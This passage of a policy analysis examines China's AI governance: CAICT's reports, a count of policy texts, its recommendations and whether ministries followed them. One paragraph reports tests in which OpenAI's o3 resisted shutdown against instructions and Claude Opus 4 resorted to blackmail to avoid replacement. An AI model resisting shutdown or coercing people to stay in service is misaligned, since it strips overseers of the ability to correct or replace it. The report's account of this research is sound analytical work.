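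CAICT also treats loss of control differently from TC260. It mentions loss of control as an operating failure, alongside wrong decisions. The dangers it names to humanity as a whole are energy use and the misuse of AI to make weapons. CAICT overstates the evidence on weapons by saying OpenAI had admitted that its o1 model posed the highest level of risk in this area. OpenAI rated the risk "medium", which is the second of four levels but was the highest rating it had given any of its models at that point.

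### A count of the policy texts

CAICT's description of agile governance, in which companies regulate themselves alongside the state, can be compared with China's policy documents. 刘 and 杨 searched Party and state websites for texts issued between January 2017 and April 2024 and kept 42 closely related to AI governance. They coded each text by hand, in two rounds, by its subject, the people it addressed and the type of document.

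Of the 42 texts, 22 were laws or regulations, a category in which 刘 and 杨 included departmental rules. Nine were plans, six were standards and only five were statements of principle. Thirty-five of the texts came out between 2021 and 2023. This suggests that China had built its system quickly, and that the self-discipline CAICT describes was still a small part of it.

A text could have several codes for its subjects and several for the groups it addressed. Data protection accounted for 35 of the 64 subject codes, algorithms for 15, general governance for 12 and computing power for two. Of the 115 group codes, only 10 were for users, while regulators, developers and suppliers had more than 30 each. 刘 and 杨 conclude that China regulates the early stages of AI development heavily and neglects what happens once people use it. They recommend giving users a right to object to automated decisions.

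The finding about data is less secure than it seems, because the search terms included "data", "network" and "information", which would bring in general data laws even if they had little to do with AI. The study also gives a national law and a minor notice the same weight. Some of the coding is debatable too. 刘 and 杨 classed the 2021 ethics requirements as a standard, although the requirements read more like a statement of principle. 刘 and 杨 also define users as the sectors that adopt AI, such as finance and medicine, but discuss them mostly as ordinary members of the public. 刘 works at the China National Institute of Standardization, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion that China needs more standards.

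The count also predates the Safety Framework, the three national standards of 2025 and the mandatory labelling standard. Adding these five documents would raise the number of standards and similar guidance from six to 11, still only half the number of laws and regulations.

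## What does it recommend, and did policy follow?

CAICT's AI Risk Governance Report of December 2024 addresses its advice to companies and gives the government much less. The Blue Book's call for controls that fit the setting in which a company uses AI is an exception. CAICT published its fullest list of recommendations a year later, in its safety governance report of January 2026, which built on the Blue Book. That list reflects CAICT's later thinking and may differ from the Blue Book's.

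### CAICT's recommendations

CAICT ends the January 2026 report with four recommendations for the short and medium term, then some broader ones for the distant future.

| Recommendation | Who should act | How | Old or new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace AI-generated content to its source | Providers of AI services | Invisible watermarks that are hard to remove | Goes further than the labelling rules of 2025 |
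| Make AI decisions easier to explain | Providers and the businesses that use their systems | Visual reports on the factors behind a decision | Old aim, more specific method |
| Manage safety as a continuous cycle | Companies | Targets, regular audits and corrections | Ordinary management practice, applied to AI |
| Test AI separately for each industry | Ministries in charge of each industry, leading firms, research institutes | Industry standards and specialised test centres | Adds to existing general tests |
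| Prepare for much more capable AI | Government, companies, industry bodies and the public | Research on "safety by design", flexible rules, international cooperation | Mostly restates official policy |

The watermarks are meant to fix a weakness in the labelling rules. CAICT points out that the hidden label in a file's metadata is easily lost when someone compresses or edits the file, and that short-video platforms still carry a lot of unlabelled AI content. A watermark in the image or sound itself would be harder to remove. CAICT wants it to show who created the content, which model they used and how it spread. This would make anonymous publishing harder, but CAICT mentions privacy only as one reason some platforms ignore each other's metadata.

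CAICT's best example of explanation is a coal mine's scheduling system, which has to show its confidence level for a decision and the factors that mattered most. A separate set of safety rules then checks the result. CAICT recommends the "plan, do, check, act" management cycle from quality control partly because AI safety is often the job of one department, which can't easily direct the lawyers, engineers and IT staff elsewhere in a large company.

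Of the four short-term recommendations, only industry tests give ministries a clear task. CAICT describes how these might work in finance, using two scales. The first has four levels for how independently a system acts. The second measures how it could affect customers' money, the institution's own money and the wider market. A tool that drafts advertisements would presumably rank low on the second scale, and one that approves loans much higher. CAICT cites a study it wrote on this scheme with a committee of the National Internet Finance Association of China.

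Outside the closing list, CAICT also suggests that trials in controlled settings and third-party tests could verify what companies report under the voluntary AI Safety Commitments. In July 2025, 18 companies reported on their progress and described 43 practices, including how they organise their safety teams and test their models, but they chose what to disclose. Such checks would make the commitments much more useful, although CAICT proposes no penalty for a company that fails.

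### A stronger warning about advanced AI

The biggest change from CAICT's earlier advice concerns loss of control. According to *AI Safety in China* (2025), by the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, CAICT published three reports in December 2024, on AI development, governance and risk governance, that addressed dangers such as loss of control and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The governance report is almost certainly the Blue Book. But in the risk governance report, CAICT treated loss of control mainly as an operating failure.

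By January 2026, CAICT was warning that AI might surpass human intelligence or become self-aware, and that nobody could be sure it would act in humanity's interests. It cited tests by Palisade Research, an American safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow it, and a separate test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84 per cent of runs to avoid being replaced. CAICT concluded that fixed defences were no longer enough and that companies had to prepare for risks they had not yet seen.

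CAICT did not mention that Anthropic had designed the blackmail scenario to leave the model few other options. The 84 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. CAICT also attributed four risk areas, including persuasion, and four risk levels to the second version of OpenAI's safety framework, when these were features of the first.

The Blue Book's recommendations are weaker than its warnings. It calls for more research on building safety into models from the start and for more international cooperation. But it proposes no computing threshold that would trigger extra checks, no duty to report dangerous abilities to the government and no official power to stop a release. TC260 had gone further in September 2024, when it proposed registering the most capable systems.

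### What Beijing had already said

Much of CAICT's policy language comes from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. CAICT acknowledges this in its 2026 report, which cites the Initiative's call for risk testing, "agile governance" and controls that vary with the type and level of risk. All three were therefore official policy more than a year before the Blue Book came out. The Blue Book develops the call for risk-based controls by advising that controls fit the setting.

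CAICT also cites the Initiative at the start of its December 2024 risk report. TC260's Safety Framework also stems from the Initiative, so when CAICT and TC260 agree, both may simply be following Xi. The Initiative also includes diplomatic demands for respect for national sovereignty, a stronger voice for developing countries and talks within the UN on an international body to govern AI. CAICT's advice to companies has little to do with these demands.

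The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 gave a more direct instruction to set up an AI safety supervision system. According to Concordia AI, the Party classed AI safety with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters as a matter of national and public safety. A Party study guide said that development must not sacrifice safety and urged officials to act early to prevent harm. The instruction appears in a passage of the decision on domestic public safety, although 韩, 周 and 徐 connect it with China's ambitions in global governance.

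Neither the decision nor the study guide settled who would supervise. In early 2025, Concordia AI was still unsure whether the instruction would lead to a national AI law or to new institutions. CAICT's procedure for companies met only part of the need, since supervision normally involves an authority checking what companies do.

### What Beijing did next

The State Council's "AI Plus" opinion of August 2025 set a target for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It listed hallucination, discrimination and models that nobody can explain as safety concerns, and called for monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. It also promised "dynamic and agile" governance involving many parties, in wording that CAICT later quoted.

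This is close to what CAICT had recommended eight months earlier, but TC260 had listed the same risks in September 2024, and at a Politburo study session in April 2025 Xi had asked for monitoring, warnings and emergency response. The opinion would probably have been much the same if CAICT had published nothing.

China released its global action plan on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Most of the 13 points in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) are about development, including computing infrastructure, data, energy and help for poorer countries. One point covers safety governance and proposes risk tests, graded controls, shared information about threats, emergency response and ways to trace AI services. CAICT's advice on shared information and tracing came later, in January 2026, so on these points CAICT followed policy.

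The plan also calls for platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. That would be hard at present because, as CAICT admits, even within the industry testers use different methods and data, so their results are difficult to compare.

CAICT is more likely to have influenced the AI ethics plan published in July 2026 under the guidance of MIIT and other bodies. According to Xinhua's *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (2026), the plan covers the whole life of an AI system, and MIIT intends to encourage companies to develop and share tools for explaining models, protecting privacy and correcting bias. MIIT also wants each company in the supply chain to know its responsibilities. CAICT, which reports to MIIT, had made similar points six months earlier. But MIIT had published its own draft measures on AI ethics in August 2025, so CAICT could easily have taken the ideas from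 MIIT.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which did not originate in the Blue Book, on the day China released the global action plan. Shanghai was the likely headquarters. The plan supports the UN's scientific panel and dialogue but does not mention the organization. Liu (刘) reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in June 2026 that China was speeding up preparations and that all countries were welcome to join. The founding agreement followed in July.

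In January 2026, six months after Li's speech, CAICT surveyed international work on AI safety but left out the organisation, one of China's main diplomatic projects on AI. The survey included the UN, the OECD, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and a technology summit in Singapore. CAICT may have left the organisation out because it did not yet exist and the survey was about current practice.

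### The general AI law

China's plans for a general AI law have changed several times. The State Council put a draft law on its legislative agenda in June 2023 and again in May 2024, when it described the draft as "under preparation". The National People's Congress referred only to "legislative projects" on AI. According to Concordia AI, a Congress official indicated in July 2024 that legislation would come gradually and that China preferred to apply existing rules flexibly or pass smaller measures.

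Policy followed the official's description more closely than the agenda. In its 2025 plan, the State Council dropped the draft law and promised only to advance legislative work for AI's "healthy development". The AI article added to the Cybersecurity Law that October was the kind of smaller measure the official had described.

Two groups of academics had already written complete drafts of an AI law. A team led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023 that would require companies to get a licence for AI on a "negative list" and make a filing for all other AI. It also proposed a national AI authority. A group led from the China University of Political Science and Law followed in March 2024 with a draft that set special duties for "critical" AI.

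The main argument for a general law is that it could choose a lead regulator, set heavier penalties and settle who pays when an AI system causes harm, which departmental rules cannot do. Opponents can point to how fast the technology changes and to the EU's delay of its high-risk rules. Ministries would also lose some of their work to a single authority.

In its January 2026 report, CAICT thanked both academic institutions for their help but did not call for a general law. It described China's system as a chain of algorithm filing, safety assessments and enforcement campaigns, and focused on helping companies comply with existing rules. That focus suits MIIT, which wants the industry to grow, but it is also natural for a practical guide, so it doesn't show that CAICT opposes a law.

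On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency, which can press for laws but has no power to pass them, announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The legislation could be a general law, or it could equally be more amendments and rules for particular services.

### Did CAICT influence policy?

If a ministry does something a year after CAICT recommends it, CAICT may have persuaded the ministry, or it may have known what the ministry was already planning. Or both may have been following an earlier instruction from the Party. The published texts could look the same in all three cases.

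"Agile governance" was among the ethical principles of 2019 and in Xi's Initiative of 2023, before it appeared in CAICT's risk report of December 2024 and the State Council's "AI Plus" opinion of August 2025. Its appearance in both later documents therefore doesn't show that the State Council borrowed the idea from CAICT.

It is harder to rule out that CAICT knew about policies long before the public did, because its staff help write standards and work closely with MIIT. MIIT's standards committee published its plan for AI safety standards in July 2025, six months before CAICT recommended separate tests for each industry, so CAICT may have been describing work already under way.

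The AI Safety Commitments are the clearest case of CAICT influencing what followed, because it is known to have drafted them. Concordia AI counted 17 initial signatories, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. In July 2025, CAICT led the release of an expanded version at the World AI Conference, with more on international cooperation and the risks of advanced AI. The idea was not entirely CAICT's, since Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, had signed similar international commitments in Seoul in May 2024, seven months before CAICT's appeared. CAICT's influence here was on companies, because the commitments remained voluntary.

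To show influence on the government, a researcher would need dated drafts or the private reports that Chinese think tanks send to officials. Standards are a good place to look because they usually name the organisations that drafted them. Shared unusual details would also help, though a common phrase such as "people-centred" proves almost nothing. For example, if a financial regulator adopted CAICT's four levels of independence together with its three measures of financial risk, coincidence would be unlikely.

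Recommendations that did not become policy matter as much as those that did. A researcher who looks only for the adopted ones will always find some, particularly if CAICT makes many recommendations and words them broadly. It would be more convincing to check what happened to every recommendation in one report and look for cases in which the government had been planning something different.

### Does CAICT speak for the government?

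CAICT is worth taking seriously as a guide to official thinking because it reports to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), drafts standards and tests the models that companies want to sell. Concordia AI calls it one of many influential government-backed think tanks and says it may publish more on AI governance than any of its peers. CAICT also knows what companies can manage. More than 30 organisations helped it set up its AI safety benchmark, which had over a million test items by January 2026. If CAICT says a requirement is impractical, MIIT will probably hear about it.

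But CAICT sees AI mostly from MIIT's perspective, and other agencies also shape AI policy. The CAC decides whether a chatbot can be released to the public, and Concordia AI notes that regulators must have access to the model before release. The planning agency has a large role in economic policy on AI, and the foreign ministry has a large role in AI diplomacy. Even on AI standards, which are close to its core work, MIIT issued its 2024 guidelines jointly with three other bodies.

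This affects what CAICT writes about. Violations of "core socialist values" come first in TC260's list of chatbot risks, but CAICT's January 2026 report does not use the phrase and refers more generally to illegal content, "red lines" and social ethics. A foreign reader could learn a lot about software security from the report but very little about how much political censorship matters to the CAC.

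CAICT recommends more testing, shared databases of software flaws and industry standards. The advice may well be right, but CAICT itself runs tests, has built such a database and drafts standards, so it would gain work and influence if the government followed the advice.

The ITU reference list names MIIT as the Blue Book's author, so a reader would reasonably take the recommendations for the ministry's. But in the copyright notices of its reports, CAICT tells anyone who uses the text or its opinions to name CAICT as the source. Before treating a recommendation as MIIT's position, a reader should look for a notice, draft rule or plan that MIIT has issued in its own name.

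CAICT came closest to speaking for the state in October 2026, in its report with the China Institute of International Studies. In the summary, they present China as a "responsible major country" that has offered the world initiatives, plans and platforms for governing AI. They say that China has grasped the trends and laws of AI development and kept improving its rules. Xi had told officials to do this, in almost the same words, at the Politburo session of April 2025. The summary is therefore a reliable guide to the official position, but it contains little that CAICT could have contributed itself.
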